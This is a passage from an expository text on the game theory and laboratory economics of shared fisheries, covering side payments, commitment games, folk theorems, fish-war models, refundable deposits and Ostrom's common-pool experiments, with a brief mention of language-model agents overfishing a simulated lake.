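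The project can also stop too early in equilibrium. For example, neither fisher signs up for the second tank if each expects the other not to. Nishimura and Shinohara rule out such equilibria by assuming that groups can coordinate their choices. They see the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a real example, because its members tightened it through a series of amendments, each requiring a set number of ratifications.

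Whether an efficient equilibrium exists depends on how each person's benefit rises with the size of the project. Shinohara (2012), in *Participation and Demand Levels for a Joint Project*, imagines three cities at different distances along a planned road. Each city benefits only if the road reaches it. An efficient equilibrium always exists when each participant has one such threshold, but there may be only inefficient ones when participants have several each. A fish stock that collapses below a known size gives its fishers something close to a single threshold. In the 12 − E model, by contrast, profit changes smoothly with every fraction of a boat.

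### Charges that fishers set for one another

Warming's fee requires an official who knows how much harm an extra boat does. *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed* (Varian, 1994) describes a compensation mechanism that gets this information from the people involved. Call two fishers Ann and Bob. Bob names the charge that Ann must pay for each of her boats. Ann names the compensation that Bob will receive for each of her boats. If their figures differ, Ann pays a penalty. They swap roles for Bob's boats, and then each chooses how many boats to use.

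Suppose each of Ann's boats costs Bob 3. If Ann names compensation of 4, Bob gains 1 on every extra boat she sends, so he lowers her charge to encourage more of them. If she names 2, he loses 1 on every extra boat, so he raises the charge. He is content only when the compensation equals the harm. The penalty leads Ann to match the charge Bob sets, so she pays exactly what her boats cost him.

A fixed charge per boat is not enough in the 12 − E model, because the harm Bob's boats do to Ann depends on how many boats she has. If each pays the other 3 per boat, each sends 3 boats and earns 18. But Ann could set Bob's charge at 7.5, which would keep him ashore, and earn 20.25 by sending 4.5 boats. A charge that varies with fleet size solves this. If a fisher with e boats pays the other 6e − e²/2, each ends up with exactly half of the fishery's profit, whatever fleet sizes they choose. Both then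 want a total of 6 boats. Pooling their earnings and splitting them equally would have the same result.

The official who collects the payments doesn't have to know anyone's costs, but Ann and Bob must know each other's, and both must take part. *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation* (Wakayama and Yamato, 2019) studies what happens when people can stay out of an efficient mechanism of this kind. In its two-person example, each person gets a payoff of 6.68 if both join, but a person who stays out while the other joins gets 6.97. In the equilibrium where both choose at random whether to join, each joins with a probability of about 95%, and this probability falls as the group grows. In large groups, people may do better with voluntary contributions, because more of them take part.

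### Promises that undo other promises

Ann and Bob might also pay each other for restraint without involving an official. Suppose each can send either 3 or 4 boats. If both send 3, they earn 18 each, and if both send 4, they earn 16 each. If only one sends 4, that one earns 20 and the other earns 15. Suppose each promises to pay 2 to the other for sending 3 boats. Then neither gains by sending 4, and the payments cancel out when both send 3.

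Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, asked whether people would choose to make such promises when they could make any others they liked. Ann can earn more with two promises of her own. She promises to give Bob's 2 back if she sends 3 boats, which frees her to send 4, and she offers Bob 1.1 for sending 3. Bob accepts because he then earns 16.1, and he would earn only 16 if he also sent 4. Ann earns 18.9 instead of 18, and the fishery's total falls from 36 to 35.

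When fishers can choose any number of boats, the temptation is greater. One of Jackson and Wilkie's examples, a market with two competing firms, has the same equations as the 12 − E model with two fishers. In the fishing version, Ann commits herself to 7.2 boats by promising Bob a ruinous sum if she sends any other number. Bob could then earn at most 5.76 by fishing, so she pays him that to stay ashore and keeps 28.8. Bob could try the same. Jackson and Wilkie prove that an outcome can be an equilibrium only if each player gets at least as much as they could by being the only one to make promises. The efficient fleet earns 36 in total, which is too little to give both fishers 28.8, so no set of promises can make it an equilibrium. In some other games, such promises destroy an efficient equilibrium that existed without them.

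Three fishers can make the efficient fleet an equilibrium with promises that would not work between two fishers alone. Each promises to pay each of the others 100 if their own fleet is anything but 2 boats. With two fishers, Ann could release Bob from such a promise by offering him the 100 back. With three, she would have to give him 200 and would receive only 100 from him. However, the old outcome with 3 boats each is also an equilibrium, and two of the three could still act together to release the third. Two fishers can get the same protection by adding a third party who does not fish and in effect holds a deposit.

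All this assumes that fishers know one another's profits and that courts can observe the fleets and will enforce every promise. Jackson and Wilkie suggest that Ann and Bob would do better with a joint contract that forbids further side deals, or one that splits the total profit evenly, so that neither gains from further promises. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players can sustain efficient outcomes more often when they take turns making offers than when they make them at the same time, whereas Jackson and Wilkie thought the order of offers mattered little for efficiency.

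### Commitments that depend on other commitments

A fisher may be willing to commit to 3 boats only if the other fisher makes the same commitment. Such promises can be circular. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) avoids this by making each commitment depend on the wording of the other, not on the action it leads to. For example, Ann could give her skipper irrevocable instructions to send 3 boats if Bob's skipper has the same instructions, and 4 boats otherwise. If Bob gives the same instructions, each earns 18. If he gives any others, Ann sends 4 boats and he earns at most 16.

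Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a rich enough set of such commitments, two players can reach any feasible division of payoffs that gives each at least what they could secure against the other's harshest play. The result extends to larger groups if the players who punish can coordinate. With six fishers, five might prefer to go ahead without the sixth, but they would already have committed themselves to punishing the sixth for staying out.

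They call these commitments voluntary because each player can decline to commit and play the original game. But the others can punish a player for declining. In the 12 − E model, the harshest punishment is to send 12 boats, which leaves the other fisher unable to make any profit. The theorem therefore allows an equilibrium in which Ann gets 35 and Bob accepts 1, although he earned 16 before anyone could commit. It also allows one in which both earn nothing. Bob does at least as well by joining as by staying out, but only because Ann would punish him for staying out.

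The number of equilibria also makes it hard to settle on one. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of different contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They think people who can talk beforehand will usually agree on one. According to Jackson and Wilkie, Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet showed in 1985 that enough rounds of unanimous voting lead to an efficient agreement. In the preliminary paper *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) proves that someone who designs the rules for making commitments can always achieve efficiency.

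Private information limits these commitments as it limits other contracts. According to *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), players who already have private information can reach only outcomes that are incentive compatible and leave nobody worse off than they could ensure on their own. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* removes the need for incentive compatibility by letting players also disclose their information conditionally on the others' commitments. Fishers could then reach any efficient outcome that each expects to be worth accepting, but they would need a way to disclose their true costs, such as audited accounts.

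## Theory of repeated fishing without binding contracts

Even without a court to enforce a contract, fishers may have a reason to keep a promise to limit their catches, because they will share the stock again next season. Anyone who cheats this year can expect the others to stop limiting their own catches.

### The folk theorem

Suppose the three fishers in the 12 − E model promise to send 2 boats each, and nobody can enforce the promise. Each earns 12 a season by keeping it. A fisher who cheats does best with 4 boats, which raises total effort to 8 and earns the cheat 16. The others can tell, because their own boats now earn 4 each instead of 6. They respond by going back to 3 boats each for good. The cheat does the same, and everyone earns 9 a season.

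Cheating therefore brings a fisher 4 more this season and 3 less in every later one. With a discount factor of δ, the later losses are worth 3(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 3δ/(1 − δ) today. Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it if

3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 4,

which means that δ must be at least 4/7. Put differently, cheating pays only if the fishers face an interest rate above 75% a season. The threat is credible too, because 3 boats each is the Nash equilibrium of a single season.

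Game theorists call results of this kind the folk theorem because they were known in the field before anyone published them. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) sets out two versions. In the version James Friedman proved in 1971, players threaten a lasting return to a Nash equilibrium of the one-season game. If the players are patient enough, this threat can support any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the equilibrium does. For three fishers, that covers every split of the 36 in which each gets more than 9. In 1986, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin used harsher threats, such as sending out the 12 boats that leave a fisher with no profit. These threats can support any outcome that gives each player more than they could get if the others tried to keep their payoff as low as possible.

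The same calculation works for n fishers. Each earns 36/n by holding back. A cheat faces 6 − 6/n boats, replies with 3 + 3/n, and earns the square of that number. After a breakdown, everyone earns 144/(n + 1)². Comparing the one-season gain with the later losses gives

δ ≥ (n + 1)² / (n² + 6n + 1).

| Fishers | Each, holding back | One who cheats, that season | Each, after a breakdown | Lowest discount factor | Highest interest rate per season |
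| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 18 | 20.25 | 16 | 0.53 | 89% |
| 3 | 12 | 16 | 9 | 0.57 | 75% |
| 6 | 6 | 12.25 | 2.94 | 0.67 | 49% |
| 11 | 3.27 | 10.71 | 1 | 0.77 | 31% |
| 100 | 0.36 | 9.18 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 4% |

One of a hundred fishers can earn 25 times the usual profit by cheating for a season, and stands to lose only about 0.35 a season afterwards. The interest rate in the last column is 4n/(n + 1)², which is also the share of the possible rent that remains when everyone fishes separately. So in this model, the promise is hardest to keep in the fisheries that would gain most from it.

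Fishers too impatient to meet these thresholds for a full solution can still achieve a partial one. A hundred fishers with a discount factor of 0.9 cannot hold the fleet to 6 boats, but they can hold it to 8.8, since a looser limit makes cheating less tempting. This yields a rent of 28 out of a possible 36, compared with 1.4 if they fish separately. Three fishers with a discount factor of 0.5 can each keep to 2.14 boats and earn 11.94, almost the full 12. Any discount factor above zero supports some restraint in this model, because a fisher who sends slightly fewer boats than the best reply loses almost nothing and gains noticeably when everyone else does the same.

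Slow detection makes cooperation harder. If the others need two seasons to notice the extra boats, the cheat earns 16 twice before cooperation breaks down, and the threshold for three fishers rises from 0.57 to 0.76.

### Levhari and Mirman's fish war

In the 12 − E model each season starts afresh, but in a real fishery this year's catch affects next year's stock. Levhari and Mirman (1980) added this effect to the theory in *The Great Fish War*, written during a period of many international conflicts over fishing rights. They measure the stock so that it settles at 1 if nobody fishes. If countries leave an amount L in the sea, next year's stock is L^α, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 1/2, for example, leaving 0.25 gives a stock of 0.5 next year. A country values a catch of c at ln c, so a 1% increase in its catch always adds the same value, however large the catch.

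To see how much a country will leave, suppose that every country takes a fixed fraction of the stock each year. If 1% more fish stay in the sea, next year's stock and catch are α% larger, those of the year after are α²% larger, and so on. After discounting, the gains add up to k% of one year's catch, where

k = αδ + (αδ)² + … = αδ/(1 − αδ).

Leaving one more fish in the sea reduces the country's catch this year by a fraction 1/c and increases the remaining stock by a fraction 1/L. The country therefore stops fishing when k/L = 1/c, or L = kc.

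A single owner has a stock of L + c, so the share left in the sea is k/(k + 1), which equals αδ. Two rival countries each apply the rule to their own catch. The stock is then L + 2c, and the share left is k/(k + 2), or

αδ/(2 − αδ).

Masoudi and Santugini (2014) prove in *Resource Extraction under Heterogeneous Growth in Demand* that two rivals have only one equilibrium when each bases its catch only on the fishery's current state.

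With α = 1/2 and δ = 0.9, a single owner leaves 45% of the fish and two rivals leave 29%. The stock settles at 0.45 under the single owner and at 0.29 under the rivals. The rivals take 71% of the stock each year, compared with the owner's 55%, but they land 17% less fish than the owner because the stock is smaller. Eleven rivals would leave only 7%. If one of two rivals always fishes first, they leave 20%, less than when they fish at the same time.

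*Fishing is not an easy game* (Da Costa, 2025), a short overview of such models, describes a case in which rivalry can decide whether the stock survives. In this case, the fish left in the sea multiply by a constant factor, with no upper limit on the stock. If they grow by 15% a year and δ is 0.9, then under joint management the stock grows by 3.5% a year net of fishing, while under two rivals it shrinks by about 6% a year, towards extinction.

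In Masoudi and Santugini's model, a country that expects its own demand for fish to rise leaves more for later. If it expects its rival's demand to rise, it catches more now, because the rival would take much of whatever it left.

As Da Costa points out, Levhari and Mirman rule out threats by assuming that each country's catch depends on the stock and not on what the other country did last year. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, dropped this assumption and gave conditions under which threats make the outcome efficient. In the example with α = 1/2, the threat of a permanent return to rivalry is enough to keep two countries following the joint plan if δ is at least about 0.55, which is close to the threshold of 0.53 for two fishers in the 12 − E model.

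### How many fishers can cooperate on a living stock?

*Fishing as a Supergame* (Hannesson 1997) used a different model and got much less encouraging numbers. Fish cost more to catch as they become scarcer, so there is a break-even stock below which fishing loses money. The fishers agree to keep the stock at its most profitable level. If one fisher cheats, he fishes the stock down to break-even in one season, and everyone does the same every season after that.

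The cheat keeps all the profit from fishing the stock down, while all N fishers share the later losses. Write π for the fishery's yearly profit under cooperation, π* for its yearly profit after a breakdown, and D for the one-off profit from fishing the stock down. Cooperation holds if

N < δ/(1 − δ) × (π − π*)/D.

Suppose a stock grows by at most 20% a year, fishing breaks even when the stock is at a tenth of its unfished size, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the unfished stock would sell for 1, Hannesson's equations give π = 0.033, π* = 0.0015 and D = 0.123. The right-hand side is 2.3, so at most two fishers can cooperate. The maximum rises to three with a discount factor of 0.95 and to fifteen with 0.99.

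In the 12 − E model, 33 fishers can keep the full agreement with a discount factor of 0.9. The agreement is harder to keep in Hannesson's model because a cheat can take fish that have accumulated over many years, earning in a single season nearly four times what the whole fishery earns in a normal year. Hannesson's figures are also for keeping the stock at its most profitable level, and a larger group might manage a less ambitious target.

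Raising the break-even stock from 10% to 90% of the unfished stock roughly doubles the number of fishers who can cooperate, because a cheat then has less to take. Raising the maximum growth rate from 20% to 50% has about the same effect, because a breakdown in cooperation then wastes more growth. *Cooperative equilibria in fisheries* (2007) adds the number of idle boats as another factor, because a state with spare boats can cheat by fishing harder or for longer.

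Differences in cost sharply reduce the number of fishers who can sustain cooperation. A fisher with lower costs than the rest can keep fishing after the others have to stop, and so loses less if cooperation breaks down. Even a modest difference cuts the number to little more than two. Cost differences can make a coalition more stable if its members let the cheapest boats do the fishing and share the proceeds, but Hannesson's fishers do not share proceeds.

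Cooperation is much easier if the fish move slowly. Hannesson also considers the case where each state fishes its own waters and the stock mixes only between seasons. A state that cheats can then fish down only the part of the stock in its own waters. With the same costs and growth as before, any number of states can cooperate at a discount factor of 0.9, and seven can at 0.85. Most stocks that stay within national waters are shared by fewer than seven states.

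### Punishing for a season, then forgiving

Fishing separately forever is an extreme response to one season of cheating. With a discount factor of 0.9, the three fishers in the 12 − E model can deter cheating by threatening to fish separately for just two seasons before going back to 2 boats each.

A harsher punishment can be even shorter. Suppose that after any cheating, all three fishers send 4 boats for one season, so nobody earns anything, and then return to 2 boats each. A fisher who refuses to take part does best with 2 boats and earns 4, but the others then restart the punishment. A fisher who cheats or refuses to punish therefore gains 4 now and loses 12 next season. Neither is profitable if δ is at least 1/3, whereas the threat of lasting breakdown requires δ to be at least 4/7.

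Polasky, Tarui and colleagues applied this idea to a living stock in *Cooperation in the commons* (2006). They look for the harshest punishment that fishers would still have reason to carry out, since it supports cooperation in the widest range of cases. Any fisher can stay in harbour and earn nothing, so no punishment can push a cheat's total future profit below zero. Their scheme reduces it to zero by making the cheat fish at a loss on a depleted stock for a while. It works if the fishers know who cheated, are patient enough, and are not too numerous for the stock's growth rate.

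Tarui, Mason and colleagues (2006), in *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions*, assume that at least three fishers share a stock and that they can see its size but not one another's catches. If too few fish remain at the end of a season, the others can't tell who cheated, so the group punishes everyone. For one season, they all fish the stock down so far that they lose money. They then let it recover and go back to cooperating. Tarui and colleagues set the loss so that it exactly cancels the later profits from cooperation. If someone holds back during the punishment, the group repeats it.

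In the numerical example, with a discount factor of 0.9, this punishment is credible with four fishers but not with three. With three, a fisher who refuses to punish may still fish at a profit because the other two leave enough fish. With four, the other three fish the stock down too far for that. Beyond four, larger groups need more patience, as is usual. The example doesn't rule out cooperation among three fishers, since a milder punishment might still sustain it.

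Faster stock growth also makes avoiding this collective punishment more tempting, whereas it helps cooperation in the 2006 model, where everyone can see who cheated. Tarui and colleagues also assume that nature never reduces the stock unexpectedly. In a real fishery, the group could mistake a bad breeding year for cheating and punish itself when no one had cheated.

### Why a known last season undoes cooperation

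All of these threats depend on another season following. Suppose the three fishers know that the fishery will close after ten seasons. Nobody can punish cheating in the tenth season, so each sends 3 boats. In the ninth, they all know that everyone will send 3 boats in the tenth whatever happens, so holding back brings no reward, and each sends 3 boats again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier season. The only equilibrium is for everyone to fish separately from the start.

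An uncertain ending does not have this effect. If the fishery might close after any season, the fishers just discount the future more heavily. Three fishers who face 10% interest can keep the full agreement if the chance of closure is at most about 37% a season. For eleven fishers, the limit is about 16%.

Each fisher has a last season, because fishers retire while the fishery goes on. In *Common-Property Resource Use and Outside Options*, Tarui models a stock that successive generations share and finds conditions under which efficient use is still an equilibrium.

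### Refundable deposits

Salizzoni and colleagues propose a way to restore cooperation when everyone knows the last season. Each season has three steps:

1. The fishers choose their boats at the same time.
2. They see one another's fleets and collect their earnings.
3. Each decides whether to hand a set sum to a neutral holder, and everyone sees who has paid.

After the last season, the holder returns the deposits to everyone except the first fisher who sent too many boats or failed to pay. After any such breach, the fishers go back to fishing separately. Nobody gets back more than they paid in, so the holder never pays one fisher out of another's deposit and needs no outside money.

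For example, take three fishers with a discount factor of 0.9 and a fishery that will last three seasons. Each fisher pays 2 after each of the first two seasons.

| Season | Value of keeping the agreement | Value of cheating now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 31.96 | 31.39 |
| Second | 24.40 | 24.10 |
| Third | 16 | 16 |

In the third season, a fisher who holds back earns 12 and recovers the deposit of 4, while a cheat earns 16 and loses the deposit. In the second season, holding back is worth 24.4 (12 − 2 now plus the discounted value of 16 next season), while cheating is worth 24.1 (16 now plus the discounted value of 9 next season). The first season works the same way. Discounted to the first season, the agreement is worth 31.96 to each fisher, compared with 24.39 for three seasons of separate fishing. The delay in getting the deposits back costs each fisher 0.56.

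The smallest stake that works is 4, which is what a fisher gains by cheating in the last season. Salizzoni and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the minimum stake depends on neither the discount factor nor the number of seasons. The fishers must pay the whole stake before fishing starts in the last season. Paying as late as possible is cheapest, as long as the payments come early enough to deter cheating in earlier seasons.

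This version would fail in a fishery that lasts only two seasons. A fisher who cheats in the first season has not yet paid a deposit, so he gains 4 and loses at most 3 in the second. Earlier proposals for international agreements took a single deposit before the start, which would solve this problem. Salizzoni and colleagues object that when people discount the future, paying everything at the outset is the most expensive way to provide a stake. Their theorem covers any outcome that the threat of lasting breakdown could support, with some margin, in a fishery that never closed. It therefore doesn't help fishers who would be too impatient to cooperate even in such a fishery.

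Their common-pool example has a stock that grows and shrinks. They suggest, but have not proved, that the stock need not stay the same from season to season, as long as there is a limit on what anyone can gain by cheating in a single season. The deposits might also have to be large. On Hannesson's figures for two fishers, fishing down the stock earns a cheat more than seven years' normal profit, and the deposit would have to be at least that much to protect the stock in the last season.

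The deposits are voluntary even in the narrowest sense, because each fisher gains by paying them and no one is forced to fish less. But the fishers must be able to trust the holder to monitor the fleets, keep the money safe, and apply the refund rule as announced. Salizzoni and colleagues accept that their scheme shifts the need for commitment from the fishers to the holder rather than removing it. They suggest that the holder could keep any deposit a cheat forfeits. This does no harm in their model, where the holder has no interests of its own, but a real holder would profit from declaring that a fisher had cheated, even if it was false. They also suggest using a smart contract, a program that releases money automatically, though it would still need reliable reports of how many boats went out.

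### Where threats are weak

The folk theorem shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but not that it will happen. Patient fishers could share the 36 equally, or give one of them 17 and the others 9.5 each. They could also send 3 boats each forever. Even so, the theorem refutes the claim that unenforced agreements can never be efficient.

Successful cooperation also attracts newcomers. If three fishers hold the fleet to 6 boats, a fourth can send 3 and earn 9, which cuts the profit of the other three from 12 to 6 each. They can let the newcomer into the agreement, but then each of the four earns 9 and the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation rises to 0.61. If anyone may enter, newcomers keep arriving until the group is too large to cooperate or there is almost no rent left to share.

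Hannesson shows that open access to even a small part of a stock can greatly reduce a fishery's value. In one example, a single state controls 95% of a stock and anyone may fish the remaining 5% on the high seas. The state keeps its part of the stock at only 75% of the best level, because outsiders take some of the benefit of its restraint. The value of the whole fishery falls by a third.

Fishers in debt may be far less patient than the interest rates in the first table require. Someone who will lose their boat unless they make a payment this season has a discount factor close to zero. Unequal shares can help in milder cases. Suppose one of the three fishers borrows at 100% a season, which makes their discount factor 0.5. That fisher would cheat on an agreement for 2 boats each, but would keep to one that allowed them 2.13 boats and the others 1.935 each. The other two would each earn 11.6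 instead of 12, and would need discount factors of at least 0.61. They would also have to know that the first fisher really was paying that rate, since any fisher could claim to be.

Finally, punishments can hurt the people who carry them out. After cooperation breaks down, three fishers earn 9 each when they could all earn 12 by forgiving the cheat. If everyone expects forgiveness, the threat of punishment deters nobody. Tarui and colleagues raise this objection to Hannesson's permanent punishment, and they see an advantage in their own scheme because it gives the group only one bad season. Cave had also looked for equilibria in which the fishers would not want to call off the punishment.

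A group that knows who cheated can avoid this problem. Suppose the cheat must stay ashore for one season while the other two send 3 boats each and earn 18 each. They have no wish to forgive the cheat, because they would then earn only 12 each. The cheat could break the rule by sending 3 boats and earning 9, but would then have to stay ashore the following season and forgo the 12 it would otherwise have earned. Accepting the punishment is worthwhile if the discount factor is at least 3/4, compared with the 4/7 required under the threat of lasting breakdown.

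## Laboratory experiments on shared resources

In a laboratory, researchers can set many conditions that a theorem has to assume, such as how many people share a resource, what each person knows and whether anyone enforces their promises. They pay the players according to their results, so overuse costs the players real money.

### Groups that could not talk

*Rent dissipation in a limited-access common-pool resource* (Walker, Gardner and Ostrom, 1990) turned Gordon's model into a game of this kind. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) describes the design. Eight people at computers receive 10 tokens each in every round, or 25 in another version. They can put tokens into a shared resource, which pays less per token as the group's total rises, or into an alternative that always pays the same, like a wage ashore. They cannot talk to one another. A session lasts 60 to 90 minutes,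 and each person earns about $15 to $25.

The game is equivalent to the 12 − E model with eight fishers, counting six tokens as one boat. The rent is greatest when the group puts in 36 tokens and falls to zero at 72. In equilibrium each person puts in 8, for a total of 64, and the group earns 39% of the maximum rent. The game has a finite number of rounds, so the theory predicts the same result in every round.

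The groups came fairly close to this on average. Groups whose members had 10 tokens each earned 34% of the possible rent, and those whose members had 25 earned 21%. A steady total of 68 tokens, only 4 above the equilibrium, would yield 21%. But the theory predicts no difference between the two versions, because everyone has at least 8 tokens in both. The difference may arise because people with more tokens can lose more by making mistakes. If everyone put in all their tokens, a 10-token group would lose half as much as it could have earned, and a 25-token group would lose twenty times as much as it could have earned.

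The theory did worse at predicting individuals. In many sessions, no player followed the equilibrium strategy. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports that many players used rules of thumb, such as putting more into the resource whenever it had just paid better than the alternative. The group's total therefore rose until returns collapsed, then fell, then rose again. Peter Deadman programmed artificial players with similar rules, and they produced the same swings and the same gap between the two versions. A group can thus end up near the equilibrium even if no one in it reasons as the theory assumes.

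In another version, heavy use could permanently destroy the resource. *Levhari and Mirman's* rivals left some fish in the sea, but *Rent Dissipation and Probabilistic Destruction of Common Pool Resources* reports that wherever the equilibrium carried a real risk of destruction, the players destroyed the resource every time, usually quickly. Some of these games also had a second equilibrium that was safe and earned almost the full rent, but the groups did not settle on it.

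### Talk and fines

In theory, talking should make no difference, because nobody enforces what the players say. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested this in *Covenants with and without a Sword* by letting players in some groups talk, in others fine one another, and in a third set do both. The players who could talk sat facing one another, worked out which total would earn the most and agreed on how many tokens each would put in. They then went back to their computers and chose in private. Afterwards they saw the group's total, so they knew if someone had cheated but not who.

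In the groups that could fine, each player saw what every numbered computer had put in, though not who was sitting at it. A player could then pay a fee to have another player fined. The fees ranged from 5 to 20 cents and the fines from 10 to 80 cents. Ostrom's 2002 chapter gives these results for groups with 25 tokens each:

| Rules | Share of possible rent | After subtracting fees and fines |
| --- | --- | --- |
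| No talk, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Discussion before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Imposed fining, no talk | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion and imposed fining | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion and fining the group voted for | 93% | 90% |

The 1998 paper gives lower figures for no talk (−3%) and repeated discussion (62%), but ranks the rules in the same order.

Groups whose players had 10 tokens each earned 99% of the possible rent when they could talk before every round. They may have done better than the 25-token groups partly because they had less to gain by cheating. Under the best agreement, each player puts in about 4.5 tokens. A cheat with 10 tokens can almost double what they earn from the resource that round, while one with 25 can put in about 20 and earn two and a half times what they would by keeping the agreement. Players in the 10-token groups broke their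 agreements 5% of the time, compared with 13% in the 25-token groups.

When someone cheated, the others complained at the next discussion. One said that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and such rebukes often sufficed to stop the cheating. Players scolded or fined the cheat and carried on cooperating. Ostrom notes that they did not use the threat of a lasting breakdown in cooperation, on which the simplest folk theorem relies.

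Janssen, Lee and Tyson list five explanations for the effect of talk. It may create a group identity, help people understand the game, show them who is cooperative, let them make commitments, or create and strengthen norms. Better understanding cannot be the whole explanation, because when the economist Robert Moir simply told players which choices would earn the group the most, they cut back for only one round. According to *Role of Information in Governing* (2013), talk also works less well when people know little about what the others are doing.

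Fining without talk was close to useless, because the fees and fines added up to more than the improvement was worth. Players fined too often, and some took revenge on those they suspected of having fined them, often the players who had put in the least. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes a game in which players moved figures around a screen to collect tokens. Talk brought lasting gains in that game too, while costly fines alone did not.

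Groups that voted for their own fines had the best result in the table, but the sample is small and partly self-selected. Six groups of experienced players could choose whether to adopt fines. Four did, and they earned 93%, with only 4% of choices breaking their agreement. The two that adopted no such agreement earned 56%, and their players defected 42% of the time. The groups that adopted fines may have been more cooperative to begin with. All six together earned about 81%, slightly less than the 85% earned by groups that had one discussion and had fining imposed on them. But the six lost less to fees and fines. They kept about 79%, compared with 67% under imposed fining, assuming the two groups without an agreement paid none.

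Discussion can also be worth paying for. In one set of experiments, a group could hold a discussion only if enough members contributed to its cost. Such a discussion is a small public good, so each member would prefer that others pay. *Communication in a Commons* reports that the cost was an obstacle in all three experiments, but that every group held some discussions and improved its results. On average, these groups earned about 80% of the possible rent.

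Researchers have since had language models play similar games. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues put five AI agents in charge of a simulated lake whose remaining fish double each month, up to a limit. The agents could talk between catches, but their agreements were not binding. All but the strongest models failed to sustain the lake and two similar resources, and even the best succeeded in only about half of the runs. The agents overused the resource more when they could not communicate. Far more capable models have replaced these, so the results mainly show that the ability to talk does not guarantee a lasting agreement.

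### What an experiment can refute

Talk changed the outcomes of these games, and some players paid to fine strangers. Standard theory had predicted that neither would happen. It expected nobody to pay for a fine, because the person who pays bears the whole cost and the group shares the benefit. *Sanctioning by Participants in Collective Action Problems* concludes that equilibrium theory cannot explain the fining that people do, in the laboratory or outside it.

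According to the theorem behind the predictions, people will not cooperate if they care only about their own money, reason backwards from the last round and expect the others to do the same. Experimenters can control the money, the number of rounds and the information, but not what the players care about. When a group earns 99% of the possible rent, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must be false of its members. That doesn't refute the theorem, which still holds for people who meet all the assumptions.

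Failures are just as limited as evidence. No number of failed groups can show that every voluntary arrangement would fail, because a group that overuses its resource under one set of rules may do well under another, as the 25-token groups did once they could talk.

Theorists can often explain a surprising result by supposing that players wanted something other than money. As with Demsetz's transaction costs, the explanation is true by definition unless there is separate evidence for the motive. One way to get it is to use the motive to predict how people will play a different game, then test the prediction.

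These experiments also do not bear on the proofs that rely on private information. All eight players had the same payoffs and knew it, and no newcomers could enter.

### Do people stay out?

In the games so far, everyone present already belonged to the group, but the theorems about outsiders concern the earlier decision whether to join. Fuhai Hong and Wooyoung Lim tested Dixit and Olson's game, in which people decide whether to take part in bargaining, in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*. They report that groups fell short of full efficiency, as the theory predicts, but that the shortfall was smaller than predicted, especially in larger groups.

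Talking before the decision helped very little, perhaps because the groups in this game have a harder agreement to reach. Players in the token game could all promise to put in the same amount, whereas the ten fishers in the hatchery example have to agree on which four will pay while the other six benefit for free.

Timothy Cason, Tatsuyoshi Saijo and Takehiko Yamato tested a game like the one in Saijo and Yamato's theorems. According to Nosenzo and Tufano's *Entry or Exit?* (2015), the experimenters found less free riding than the theory predicts as the rounds went on. This was mainly because participants spitefully gave less than would have been best for themselves in order to hurt those who had opted out.

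Saijo and Yamato's example of voluntary giving between two people shows how powerful spite can be. The second person gains by staying out because the first then gives 2 units. If the first person gives only 1 unit out of spite, they lower their own payoff by 0.39 but leave the second with only 4, less than the 4.296 from taking part.

Spite could also make a unanimity clause credible. If one of six fishers refuses to sign and the other five give up on the agreement, each of the five ends up only 0.26 worse off than if they had gone ahead without the sixth, while the one who refused ends up 13.06 worse off. People who resent being exploited might well accept that small loss to punish the refuser, and if so, refusing is risky.

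McEvoy's *Not It* shows that the same feelings may also prevent agreements. Ten people had a minute to decide whether to join an agreement, and could see the others' decisions as they came in. If enough of them joined, each member had to contribute one unit, which was worth 3 experimental dollars to each of the ten people. Otherwise, nobody contributed anything. Everyone also started with 8 experimental dollars, which were exchanged at ten to the US dollar. McEvoy set the threshold at the smallest number of members who would gain by contributing, as in a minimum-participation clause.

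| | Cheap contribution | Expensive contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost per member | 7 | 15.08 |
| Members required | 3 | 6 |
| Each member earns, at the threshold | 10 | 10.92 |
| Each outsider earns, at the threshold | 17 | 26 |
| Agreements that took effect | 96% | 62% |
| Average contributions, counting failures as zero | 4.10 | 3.81 |

Each treatment had 52 trials, with the groups reshuffled after every round. In theory, the players who decide first should opt out, leaving the rest no choice but to join. Exactly three of the ten players would then join when contributing was cheap, and six when it was expensive. In the cheap version, however, most of those who decided early joined, and an average of 4.1 players contributed, more than the predicted three. In the expensive version, at least half of the players in each of the first four positions opted out, and many agreements failed.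 The average was 3.8, well below the predicted six.

The theorem therefore predicted a worse outcome than occurred in one game and a better one in the other. In the expensive version, once four people have opted out, all of the remaining six have to join. A player who refuses to join gives up 2.92 and costs each of the four outsiders 18. McEvoy suggests that some players may have refused in order to punish the outsiders, but the experiment cannot show whether they did. The expensive version also needed more members and made opting out more rewarding.

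In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011), groups first voted on how many members their agreement would require, and then each person decided whether to join. When the most efficient agreement included everyone, agreements formed most of the time, and most of them were efficient. In other games, efficiency required only half of the group to contribute, so the other half could ride free. Agreements formed in just over half of those trials. The efficient agreement formed in 23% of the trials, and one that included everyone formed in 18%, although the extra contributions were wasted.

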